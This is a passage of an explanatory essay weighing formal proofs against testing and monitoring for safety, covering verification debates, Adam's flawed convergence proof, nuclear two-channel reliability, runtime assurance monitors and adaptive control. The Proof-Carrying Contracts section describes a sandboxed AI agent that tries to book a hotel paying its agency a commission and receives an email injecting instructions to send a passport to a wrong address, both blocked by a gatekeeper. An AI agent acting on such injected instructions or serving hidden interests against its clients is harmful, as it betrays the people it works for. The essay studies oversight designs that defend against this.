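E = mv²/2 + kx²/2

stays constant. The first term is never negative, so |x| can never exceed √(2E/k). Someone who knows only that k is 100 newtons per metre and E is at most 2 joules can promise that the weight will never move more than 20 centimetres from rest. The promise holds for all time, without a simulation and without the exact starting state.

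This is a good answer for springs, but extending it to another system requires a comparable bound for that system. Ammann's attempt at one for biology, a test of whether a viral protein can let a virus into a human cell, is still a proposal. A bound on a chatbot's influence on its readers is hard to imagine, and Dickson's argument seems right in that case.

### A wager on a lock

A mechanical lock is much simpler than a body or a brain, and advocates of provable safety have suggested one as a demonstration project. Ben Goldhaber, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has bet Hatfield-Dodds $1,000 against $10,000 that someone can build a lock with a proof that nobody can pick it.

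Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless someone has formally verified a design for a mechanical lock, including against mechanical picking, and at least three consistent copies have been made. If such a lock exists, lock-pickers have until the end of 2027 to defeat it, perhaps in an open challenge at the hacker conference Defcon. They get the design in advance, and the proof must cover at least a thousand possible keys. Hatfield-Dodds wins if anyone succeeds, and Goldhaber wins if credible experts try and fail. If no credible expert tries, or if it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each gives half of his stake to charity.

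Leaving that last outcome aside, Goldhaber breaks even if his chance of winning is 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent, so he can accept the bet without thinking the lock is likely. Hatfield-Dodds needs about a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of such a lock, and Hatfield-Dodds seems likely to win on the first condition. His win would be weak evidence that the lock is impossible, because he also wins if nobody tried to build it. It would be stronger evidence against the idea that physical guarantees are close to practical use.

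The two men also had trouble with the specification. A device that works the mechanism in a way no locksmith has thought of should presumably count as picking, but a robot arm that takes the key out of the owner's pocket should not. One onlooker said that defining "pick" is a large part of what makes the proof difficult and suggested leaving the question to an arbiter, and the bettors have appointed one.

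### Where confidence comes from

Omohundro also uses bridges as an example in his reply to Dickson. Engineers have precise rules for building bridges and know where the rules apply, so an AI system could supply a machine-checked proof that each design follows them. The proof would not show that the rules are good. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), the best-known attack on program verification, points out that engineers trust the equations for stress in a structure because they see bridges that stand.

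De Millo and colleagues argued that even in mathematics, a published proof doesn't settle whether a theorem is true. Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw in it. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem gradually, as they explain it to each other, put it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work. A proof that a program meets its specification gets none of this attention, because it is long, shallow and too dull to read. De Millo and colleagues concluded that such a proof could not affect anyone's confidence in the program.

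They also objected that the specifications of real systems are enormous and change all the time. The payroll of the French national railway, for instance, used more than 3,000 pay rates. Changing one line can wreck a large program, so they saw no reason to think that proofs of small parts would add up to a proof of the whole. And they feared that designers who believed a system could not fail would remove its safety margins. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, had already left out special provisions for handling errors because they reasoned that verified programs shouldn't produce any.

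The magazine printed a long set of replies as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). W. D. Maurer, who taught verification, answered that proofs of a program's parts combine into a proof of the whole. A main program with n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs, and a careful change to one part leaves most of the other proofs intact. He added that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces, yet programmers trust compilers. He also admitted that verifying a two-page program for writing cheques would cost about $10,000. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport compared an unverified program to a mathematical conjecture.

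De Millo and colleagues replied that there was no objective evidence that verification worked as well as even ad hoc testing. A letter from Richard Hill, who had worked on statistical software for ten years, gave them some support. He couldn't recall one case in which a proof would have helped, and the errors that caused him the most trouble were in specifications. He cited a survey of 69 organisations in which maintenance and enhancement took 48 per cent of staff hours. Emergency fixes and routine debugging took 17 per cent of that, or about 8 per cent of all hours. These figures measure staff time, though, and a bug that takes an hour to fix can still do great harm before anyone notices it.

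In later remarks on his *Letter to the Editor*, Lamport said the paper made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions about verification. He thought it set sensible engineering against a view of verification that only naive enthusiasts held, although he admitted there were quite a few of them. The magazine's editor, Moshe Vardi, called the paper misguided in 2010. DeMillo and Lipton (2010) responded in *Too Much Debate?*, where they stood by their predictions that human-written proofs of real systems would not work and that formally specifying real systems would remain impossibly difficult. They asked where the formal specification of Windows 7 was.

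The first prediction has not held up. In 1979 De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds a program to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines and the message "VERIFIED", and they said this would never happen. Claude's library proofs are about thirty times that length, and the checker accepts them. People don't need to read the proofs because they can scrutinise the checker's kernel instead, and they come to trust it through use, as they do bridge equations. The second prediction has held up better. Nobody has a formal specification of everything people want from an operating system like Windows, and in *discussion about proving again*, Lipton (2022) still bases the argument on how complex correctness is for real systems.

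### Programs as physical processes

The philosopher James Fetzer saw a more basic problem with program verification than tedious proofs. We can deduce an algorithm's properties because it is a logical structure, but a program is a causal model of that structure, and people can learn what it does on a physical machine only from experience. In *Program verification*, Fetzer (1988) concludes that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is impossible even in theory.

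In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the magazine, Ardis, Basili and eight other verification researchers (1989) called Fetzer's article ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous. They objected that he had cited nobody who promised an absolute guarantee about hardware, and that he had overlooked a large body of work on verifying compilers, operating systems and circuits. Fetzer replied that two of the field's leading figures, Hoare and Dijkstra, had aimed at certainty. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but can't apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which can apply to them but isn't conclusive. He didn't think verification was useless, but he thought people shouldn't pursue it in the false belief that it guarantees performance.

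Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes in a few lines the claim that nobody can verify any program. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is a statement that is always true, every program meets it and the proof takes one step, so it is possible to verify a real program. But such a specification doesn't describe what the machine will do, which was Fetzer's concern.

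His distinction fits the form "if A, then P". Deduction can establish the conditional, but only measurement can support the claim that a particular chip satisfies A. Advocates who write A into the theorem can agree with him, but they must give up the everyday meaning of "guaranteed". The blogger egdaylight complains that most verification researchers still haven't taken the objection seriously and say "program" when they mean some other representation of it.

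### Adam, an optimizer with a faulty proof

Engineers often use a method before anyone can prove it works. De Millo and colleagues mention Reverse Cuthill-McKee, an algorithm for reordering large systems of equations, which programmers preferred to the original version for years before a proof showed that it was better. The optimizer Adam is a more awkward case for theory because its published proof was wrong.

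Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in 2014 to train neural networks. For each weight, it keeps a fading average m of recent gradients (the slope of the error) and a fading average v of their squares. Leaving out minor corrections, each update changes the weight by −a·m/√v, where a is the step size. Weights with large recent gradients therefore take smaller steps relative to the gradient. Kingma and Ba's theorem stated that, for a series of convex (bowl-shaped) loss functions arriving one at a time, Adam's average loss would approach that of the best fixed choice of weights.

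*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2018) identified the error in Adam's original convergence proof. The proof required that a/√v never increase. But v is a fading average of squared gradients, so it shrinks after a large gradient has passed, and a/√v can then grow.

A small version of their counterexample fits in a table. In this version, x lies between −1 and 1, and the costs 3x, −x and −x repeat forever. The costs in each cycle add up to x, so the best choice is x = −1. Ordinary gradient descent moves x in the right direction, changing it by −3 + 1 + 1 = −1 times the step size per cycle. Adam, in this example, sets m to the latest gradient and v to a tenth of its old value plus nine tenths of the latest gradient squared. After a few cycles, v settles into a repeating pattern.

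| Cost | Gradient | v | Move, in units of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3 | 8.21 | −1.05 |
| −x | −1 | 1.72 | +0.76 |
| −x | −1 | 1.07 | +0.97 |

The moves add up to +0.68, so Adam drifts to x = 1, the worst point available. The large gradient raises v immediately, which shrinks its own step, but its effect on v has mostly decayed by the time the small gradients come. Reddi and colleagues proved that a similar problem exists for every fixed choice of the two averaging rates in the usual range, including the default settings. They proposed a variant, AMSGrad, that uses the largest v so far.

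Most engineers kept using Adam, and it or its close relative AdamW remained the usual choice for training large language models for years. They had some reason to, because the counterexample depends on choosing the problem after the settings, whereas an engineer starts with a problem and then adjusts the settings. With the default settings, v keeps 99.9 per cent of its old value at each step. In the example above, it would stay close to 11/3, and Adam would move in the right direction by about 0.52 per cycle.

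Later papers restored some of Adam's convergence guarantees, though the two results described here don't show that the trained network performs well. *A Simple Convergence Proof of Adam and Adagrad* (Défossez, Bottou, Bach and Usunier, 2020) assumes that the slope of the error function changes at a limited rate and that the gradients never exceed some bound. Under these assumptions, the expected gradient shrinks towards zero as runs get longer, if the engineer matches the step size and the averaging to the length of the run. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification on Update Rules* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) drops the bound on gradients and shows that if v fades slowly enough for the problem, Adam reaches the neighbourhood of points where the gradient is zero. It reaches the points themselves only under an extra condition, which makes the noise in the gradients vanish there.

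Adam shows that a method can work well even though its convergence theorem is false, and that users may lose little by ignoring the theorem. It is weaker evidence about safety, because an engineer can easily see that a training run has diverged, change a setting and start again, but no one can undo the release of a pathogen. The example also reflects some selection bias, since people remember the unproved methods that worked.

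Before the later proofs, an engineer could say that Adam had worked on the problems people had tried, but had no sound theorem about the next one. Defenders of heuristic correction have to concede that, in general, success on past cases doesn't guarantee success on the next. De Millo and colleagues say that people cannot create perfect mechanisms and must plunge into activities they don't understand. Even a sound statistical bound on the failure rate doesn't identify which cases will fail. If Hypothesis runs all night without finding a list that breaks the sorting function, the developer still has no guarantee about any list it didn't try.

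## The case for treating a proof as conditional evidence

A third position is to keep both methods. Its supporters prove what they can, write down what the proof assumes, gather evidence for each assumption from tests and experience, and monitor the system in operation for signs that an assumption has failed. They treat a proof as evidence that if the assumptions A hold, then the property P holds, and they weigh it together with the evidence for A. Fetzer's relative verification comes close to this, but researchers on safety-critical systems also try to calculate how much weight such a proof deserves.

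### The model and the world

On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers had not predicted. The officials who met to assess the threat thought an attack very unlikely, partly because the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. Smith (1985) concluded in *The Limits of Correctness* that there is no reason to think a proof that the system was correct would have prevented the false alarm.

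Smith describes a model between the computer and the world. Designers write both the program and its specification in terms of this model, which has to leave things out to be usable. A proof of correctness shows that the program and the specification agree, but it does not show whether the model fits the world. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this agreement "relative consistency" rather than "correctness".

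Smith gives the example of a program that factors numbers. The specification requires the program, given C, to produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that it does, then tries it on 14 and gets 1 and 14. After she adds that neither factor may be 1, the next version might return −1 and −14. Smith still thought proofs useful, because people who attempt one have to make their model explicit and often find bugs in the process. But an attempted proof does not reveal what the model omits, such as the moon. A simulation has the same limitation because it runs the program against the same model. Smith concluded that a proof is at best extra insurance on top of experience in real use.

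### How much risk a proof removes

Let A now stand for everything a guarantee depends on, including the assumption that the proved property rules out the harm in question. The overall probability of harm is then

P(harm) = P(A) × P(harm given A) + P(not A) × P(harm given not A).

A valid proof sets P(harm given A) to zero. It does nothing about the harm that occurs when an assumption fails.

Suppose that without a proof, harm has probability 0.001 when A holds and 0.1 when it fails. If A holds with probability 0.98, the total probability of harm is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.1, or about 0.0030. A proof removes the first term and leaves 0.0020.

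| P(A) | Risk without a proof | Risk with a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.0030 | 0.0020 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0010 | 0.00001 |

The proof removes a little under 0.001 of risk in both cases. That is a third of the total risk when P(A) is 0.98, and 99 per cent when P(A) is 0.9999. A proof is therefore most useful where its assumptions already have good support. Where they don't, engineers may reduce risk as much by making the assumptions more likely to hold. For example, raising P(A) from 0.98 to 0.99 would remove about as much risk as the proof does.

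If twenty independent assumptions each have a 0.999 probability of holding, the probability that they all hold is only about 0.98. To raise that to 0.9999, each assumption would need a probability of about 0.999995, and few assumptions about roads or people deserve that much confidence.

A proof can also increase risk if it changes how people behave. De Millo and colleagues feared that designers who believed in a proof would remove their safety margins. If that doubled the probability of harm when A fails, from 0.1 to 0.2, the system with P(A) = 0.98 would have a risk of 0.0040 with the proof, compared with 0.0030 without it. The formula also treats P(not A) as fixed, which is wrong if an adversary seeks out the cases where A fails.

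### The possibly perfect channel

The Sizewell B nuclear plant in the UK has two protection systems. Either can shut down the reactor, so a needed shutdown fails only if both systems fail. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the system was required to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, the occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

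As with the camera and the laser scanner, multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the channels fail independently. But in experiments, independently written programs tended to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1 per cent of demands are hard. Each channel fails on a tenth of the hard demands, independently of the other, and never fails on an easy one. Each channel then fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and both fail together on 1 in 10,000, whereas multiplying the two rates would give 1 in a million.

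Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a multiplication that does work. They ask a different question about the simple channel: what is the probability that it contains any fault that could ever make it fail? They call a channel "possibly perfect" if it is simple enough for people to claim seriously that it has none. Let p be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and q the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The simple channel can fail only if it is imperfect, so

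P(both fail) ≤ P(complex channel fails and simple channel is imperfect) = p × q.

The multiplication works because imperfection is a property of the whole channel and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Once p is known, learning that the simple channel has a fault somewhere gives no information about whether the complex one will fail on a randomly chosen demand. The bound is conservative because it assumes that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does.

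In this calculation, random testing can support values of p down to about 1 in 10,000. A proof lowers q, though not to zero, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that q could credibly be between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 for a thoroughly analysed channel, but they acknowledge that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities. A single failure in the final tests would refute the claim that the channel is perfect.

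They also allow for mistakes that affect both channels, such as a misunderstanding of when the reactor needs to shut down. If C is the probability of such a mistake, and they assume that it always leads to failure, the bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × p × q.

This has the same form as the risk formula, with C as the probability that the shared assumptions fail. With C = 0.00001, p = 0.001 and q = 0.01, it gives about 2 failures in 100,000 demands. Cutting p and q to 0.0001 each would reduce their product to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of C. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors never claim a probability below 1 in 100,000 for such common causes, so even a perfect proof of the simple channel could not support a lower failure probability for the pair.

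In practice, nobody knows p and q exactly, and an assessor who sees the complex channel fail in testing may also start to doubt the simple one. Her beliefs about the two numbers will therefore not be independent, as Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*. Littlewood and Povyakalo address the same problem in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*. Littlewood and Rushby sum up their rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If she is 95 per cent sure that p is below 1 in 10,000 and 90 per cent sure that q is, her doubts add up to 15 per cent, so she can be at least 85 per cent sure that the pair fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100 million. For a nuclear plant, 15 per cent is a lot of doubt.

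### Runtime assurance

Engineers can use the same division of labour while a system runs, with a simple component guarding a complex one. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A collision-avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues use the incident to introduce runtime assurance in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). Runtime assurance works the same way whether a person or a neural network is flying.

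The basic version, known as a Simplex architecture, repeats four steps many times a second:

1. The advanced controller, which nobody has verified, proposes an action.
2. The monitor uses the system model to predict the state that the action would lead to one time step later.
3. The monitor checks whether that state is in the recoverable set, the set of states from which the backup controller can keep the system within its safety limits indefinitely.
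4. If it is, the action goes ahead unchanged. If not, the backup controller acts instead.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes this switching rule as a single equation with two cases.

The recoverable set is smaller than the set of states that break no rule at present. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no controller can save it. If the car is d metres from the wall, moving at v metres per second, and can brake at b metres per second squared, then it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. The recoverable set is therefore every state with

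d ≥ v²/(2b).

If b = 8 and v = 20, the stopping distance is 25 metres. The car is 27 metres from the wall, and the advanced controller proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for the next tenth of a second. The car would then be about 24.99 metres from the wall, moving at 20.2 metres per second, and would need 25.5 metres to stop. The monitor rejects the action, the backup controller brakes fully, and the car stops 2 metres from the wall. Had the car been 28 metres away, the monitor would have allowed it to accelerate.

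The proof of safety is short. If the state is in the recoverable set now, either the monitor has found that the proposed action keeps it there, or the backup controller takes over and keeps it there. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The proof doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works, so it holds even if that controller is a faulty or malicious neural network.

For many machines, the recoverable set has no simple formula. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) uses the backup controller's region of attraction instead. Stability proofs are useful here because a set V(x) ≤ c that a Lyapunov function V certifies for the backup controller can serve as the recoverable set, provided it lies entirely within the safety limits. If the estimated set is too small, the monitor interrupts the advanced controller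 more often than necessary, and if it is too large, the proof is false.

Runtime assurance also makes frequent updates easier. Hobbs and colleagues explain that developers can change the advanced controller without verifying the monitor and backup again, though they should still have some confidence in the advanced controller. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for language models. The model adjusts goals and limits every few seconds or minutes, its outputs pass through a safety filter, and a certified controller handles the physical system within milliseconds.

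### Filters built on barrier functions

A controller that drives normally until the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can is safe but crude. A safety filter built on a barrier function changes the proposed action as little as it can. The barrier function h gives each state a number, which is zero or positive inside the recoverable set and negative outside it. Among the available actions that satisfy

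dh/dt ≥ −αh,

the filter chooses the one closest to the advanced controller's proposal. The designer picks the positive constant α. The condition allows h to fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If the condition always holds, h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which is never negative, so a system that starts in the recoverable set stays there. A Lyapunov function, by contrast, has to keep decreasing until the system reaches the desired state. A barrier function lets the system move freely within the set.

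For the car, a suitable choice is h = d − v²/(2b), the distance left over after a full stop. If u is the acceleration, then d changes at the rate −v and v at the rate u, so

dh/dt = −v(1 + u/b).

While the car is moving towards the wall, the condition therefore becomes

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

With α = 1, b = 8 and v = 20, a car 45 metres from the wall has h = 20 and may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 35 metres it has to brake at at least half strength, and at 25 metres, where h is zero, it has to brake fully. The car can always comply, because full braking satisfies the condition everywhere in the set. A designer has to prove that compliance is always possible for each new h, since the filter is useless in a state where no available action satisfies the inequality.

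These filters usually solve a small optimisation problem at every step. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* objects to the computing time this takes and to chattering, in which the command jumps rapidly back and forth. It favours the Simplex design for machines with little spare computing power.

### What the monitor and backup assume

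Both calculations for the car took b = 8. On an icy road, b might be 4, and the car would need 50 metres to stop from the same speed. The monitor would still allow 20 metres per second at 25 metres from the wall, and the car would hit the wall at about 14 metres per second. The proof would still be valid, but the system model would be wrong. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates from it significantly, and they suggest using a model that allows for a range of behaviour. A designer who assumes b = 4 gets a guarantee for both roads, but the car then has to keep twice as far from the wall on a dry road as it would with b = 8.

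The monitor also needs accurate measurements of distance and speed, and it has to finish its calculation before the next step. The backup controller needs working brakes, and the system has to start inside the recoverable set. The backup may have had little real use before it has to act, so engineers need to test it separately.

A component that the monitor shares with the controller can disable both. In Littlewood and Rushby's analysis, the rate of undetected failures in a monitored system is at most

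M + F × q,

where F is the failure rate of the main controller, q is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures caused by whatever the two share. A monitor with q = 0.001 makes F × q a thousand times smaller than F, but it does nothing about M.

Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two of its engines stopped because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used whichever appeared healthier. The one it chose had a fault that prevented its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate unit could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. The same flawed criterion for a healthy computer therefore left the pumps without commands and suppressed the warning. Littlewood and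 Rushby argue that the monitor should have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier. Correct fuel distribution is the kind of property that appears in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe.

A monitor can also do harm by raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, went into a series of stalls in May 1997. One of its monitors treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, because its designers had thought such rates implausible. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the pilots' main displays went blank for a while as they tried to recover. The monitor had met its specification, so proving that it did would not have helped. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that there is little point in perfecting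 a monitor if the property it checks is a poor sign of the event it should detect.

### Monitoring a system that has a guarantee

Hatfield-Dodds thinks runtime monitoring is an excellent idea, but he objects that it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. His objection is fair if "guarantee" has its everyday meaning, that harm cannot happen, because there would then be nothing to monitor.

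In the conditional sense, though, the monitor checks for failures of A, which the proof cannot prevent. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a self-driving car validated for certain weather and sensor conditions, which has to keep checking on the road whether those conditions still hold and decide what to do if they don't. Littlewood and Rushby accept that a monitor is redundant if the safety case is sound, but they want one because the safety case may be flawed.

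In the earlier example with P(A) = 0.98, the proof left a risk of 0.0020, all of it from failed assumptions. If a monitor and backup prevent nine-tenths of the harm in those cases, the risk falls to 0.0002, a much larger proportional reduction than the proof achieved.

With P(A) = 0.9999, the case for monitoring is weaker. The proof has lowered the risk to 0.00001, and the same monitor would reduce it to 0.000001. But if the monitor raises a false alarm on 1 use in 1,000, and 1 false alarm in 100 causes harm, it adds a risk of 0.00001 and makes the system slightly less safe overall. So Hatfield-Dodds's objection has some force when the assumptions are very well supported, though the reason is the harm false alarms cause.

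Some assumptions also cannot be monitored. A sensor can measure how well the tyres grip the road, but nothing on board can detect that the specification left out something people care about.

### Proof-Carrying Contracts

Most of these examples come from machines with a physical state. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the same approach to AI agents that spend money, send documents and make bookings. Its design is a detailed version of the gatekeeper from the Guaranteed Safe AI proposals. The October 2026 release includes proofs that the Lean checker accepts.

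In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract lets the agent commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. A program called the Airlock holds the passport and the agency's fee, and runs the agent in a sandbox, where it can act on the outside world only through the Airlock. Before each tool use, the agent must submit a proof that the contract's clauses will hold throughout the operation. If the proof fails, the Airlock doesn't run the tool.

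The Airlock generates the statement to be proved, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. The statement covers every state consistent with what the agent can see and every outcome the tool's model allows. The agent also has to show that the model allows at least one outcome. Otherwise it could get approval for an operation the model doesn't cover, because any claim about all outcomes is true when there are none.

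The agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating yet and so there is no valid proof. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, and repeating the request returns the same recorded answer. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an address that isn't the consulate's. The Airlock blocks that too, without detecting either the agency's conflict of interest or the malicious email. Between tool calls, the Airlock also runs a control step that works much like a backup controller. If the consulate refuses the visa or the 30-day deadline gets too close, this step ends the contract and refunds the fee.

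Ciliberto and colleagues separate compliance with the contract from safety in the world, and cite Smith's argument that a proof cannot bridge the gap between a model and reality. Their first theorem is about compliance. It states that the recorded state satisfies the clauses at every moment, whatever the agent requests, under four assumptions:

- the proof checker is sound;
- the tool models cover everything the tools and outside events can do to the recorded state;
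- the control step starts the contract in a compliant state and keeps it compliant;
- the Airlock runs as specified.

A separate theorem about safety in the world needs two further assumptions: fidelity, that the records remain a valid description of the world, and adequacy, that any world a compliant record describes is safe. For the travel budget, the Airlock records an upper limit for each payment, and the contract keeps the sum of these limits below 2,000 euros. If no payment exceeds its limit, the family spends less than 2,000 euros. But if the hotel's payment service adds a fee that pushes a charge over its limit, the family may overspend even though every proof remains valid.

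Ciliberto and colleagues extend these results to every possible agent by also assuming that the sandbox isolates the agent. None of the assumptions then depends on the agent's honesty or competence. In terms of the risk formula, this is the design's main attraction. People have little evidence about how a stranger's AI agent will behave, but they can inspect a sandbox, a proof checker and the terms of a payment service, and reuse that evidence for the next agent.

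The parties record how they will deal with each assumption. They may prove it from more basic assumptions, or make a named party responsible for it, as when a payment provider promises never to exceed an agreed charge. They may also reduce the risk with tests and monitoring, or accept it. They can then use the resulting tree to find which contracts to review if, say, the provider changes its rules.

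The theorems don't show that the arrangement is practical. Agents have to find proofs quickly enough to get their work done, and people have to understand the contracts they sign. Ciliberto and colleagues discuss both problems but leave the solutions to later work. They also describe how a contract could require a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. The agent could then prove that every booking complied and collect its fee, even if the family's hotel room was for the wrong week.

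## Stability proofs that failed on neglected dynamics in adaptive control

An adaptive controller changes its own gains while it runs. This helps with machines whose behaviour varies too much for one fixed setting, such as an aircraft that climbs from dense air to the edge of space. Engineers first built adaptive controllers by trial and error. By 1980 they had designs with stability proofs, but within a few years other researchers showed that these designs could become unstable on systems only slightly more complicated than those the proofs covered.

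### The X-15 crash

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) describes the MH-96, an adaptive controller carried by one of the three aircraft, the X-15-3. The controller's designers wanted the highest gain that would not cause instability, and they expected instability to appear as an oscillation of about half a cycle per second. The MH-96 therefore filtered its own output for oscillations near that frequency. It lowered the gain when they exceeded a threshold and raised it when they didn't.

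This was heuristic correction, made automatically in flight without a stability proof, and it worked well for years. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with fixed gains, especially during re-entry, and engineers didn't have to prepare a table of gains for different flight conditions. Karl Johan Åström (2018), in his slides *Adaptive Control*, calls this period the brave era, when engineers would "develop an idea, hack a system and fly it".

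On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls of the X-15-3 at 85,000 feet. The aircraft drifted off its heading, peaked at 266,000 feet and entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the MH-96 adaptive controller began a sustained oscillation that prevented him from pulling out of the dive. The aircraft broke apart at about 65,000 feet, killing Adams.

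Dydek and colleagues had no flight recordings, so they reconstructed the events from the radio transcript and simulated them. They modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted, spun and dived much as the real one had, although it never recovered from the spin. When they replaced the MH-96 with a controller based on Lyapunov theory, the simulated aircraft completed its flight. They conclude that with such a controller all 200 flights would have been safe.

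That goes well beyond their evidence. They simulated one failure on one planned trajectory, and a loss of control effectiveness is the kind of fault their design allows for. In her lecture slides, Hovakimyan, who later developed a rival kind of adaptive controller, blames the crash on a controller that was "stable, albeit non-robust". A controller is robust if it stays stable when the real system differs from the system model. In a longer article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), Dydek and colleagues describe how sobering lessons about the trade-off between performance and stability led the field towards provably stable controllers.

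### Proofs for controllers that adapt

Let y now be the speed of the motor, and suppose the designer knows that it follows dy/dt = −ay + bu but doesn't know a or b, only that b is positive. She wants the motor to respond to a commanded speed r in the same way as a reference model,

dy_m/dt = −3y_m + 3r.

The controller applies u = gr − ky, with two adjustable gains. If a = 1 and b = 2, then k = 1 and g = 1.5 make the motor match the reference model exactly. Since the designer doesn't know that, the controller starts from a guess and adjusts both gains using the error e = y − y_m:

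dk/dt = γey and dg/dt = −γer.

The positive constant γ is the adaptation rate. When the speed is positive and too high, for example, k rises and the feedback becomes stronger.

Write k₀ and g₀ for the unknown matching gains. The Lyapunov function includes the errors in the gains as well as the error in the speed:

V = e²/2 + b[(k − k₀)² + (g − g₀)²]/(2γ).

The adaptation law makes every term that contains an unknown gain cancel in the derivative of V, which leaves

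dV/dt = −3e².

V therefore never rises, so the error e and both gains stay bounded. A further argument shows that e goes to zero. Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, work through a similar proof and point out that it doesn't show the gains converge to their correct values. V can stop falling while the gains are wrong if e is zero.

The result holds for every starting speed, bounded command, initial guess at the gains and adaptation rate, but it assumes that the equation has the right form. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) explain in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that the proofs of the time required the designer to know the system's relative degree (roughly the number of integrations between the input and the output) and an upper limit on its order (the number of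 state variables). The motor equation has a relative degree of one.

These assumptions let the designer make the part of the loop that produces the error "strictly positive real", which implies that its output never lags its input by more than 90 degrees. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) observe that small neglected time constants can destroy this property. If the motor has a further lag with time constant τ, its response lags by more than 90 degrees at all frequencies above 1/√τ radians per second. Even a time constant of a ten-thousandth of a second breaks the assumption above 100 radians per second. Real motors, sensors and amplifiers all have some lag, so no physical system satisfies the assumption exactly.

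### Rohrs's example

Engineers often write a linear differential equation as a fraction called a transfer function, in which s stands for differentiation. The motor equation dy/dt = −y + 2u becomes 2/(s + 1). Rohrs and colleagues took this as the system model and simulated a system with an additional factor:

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

Leaving out the second factor looks reasonable because that factor passes slow signals through unchanged, and its transients die out about fifteen times as fast as the motor's, with hardly any oscillation.

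With a fixed feedback gain k, the behaviour of the full loop depends on the roots of

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k.

The loop is stable when all the roots have negative real parts. For a cubic with positive coefficients, this means the product of the two middle coefficients must exceed the last one. Here 31 × 259 = 8,029, so 229 + 458k must be less than 8,029. The gain k must therefore stay below about 17.03, whereas the proof for the first-order equation allowed any positive gain. At the limit, the polynomial factors into (s + 31)(s² + 259), and the loop oscillates at √259, or about 16.1 radians per second.

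The simulations started at k = 0.65, far below the limit, so an engineer who tested the loop with its initial gains would have found nothing wrong. The adaptation law then raised the gain. The simplest case has a command of zero and a constant disturbance of 3 added to the output. The reference model then stays at zero, so the error equals the measured output z, and the law becomes

dk/dt = γz².

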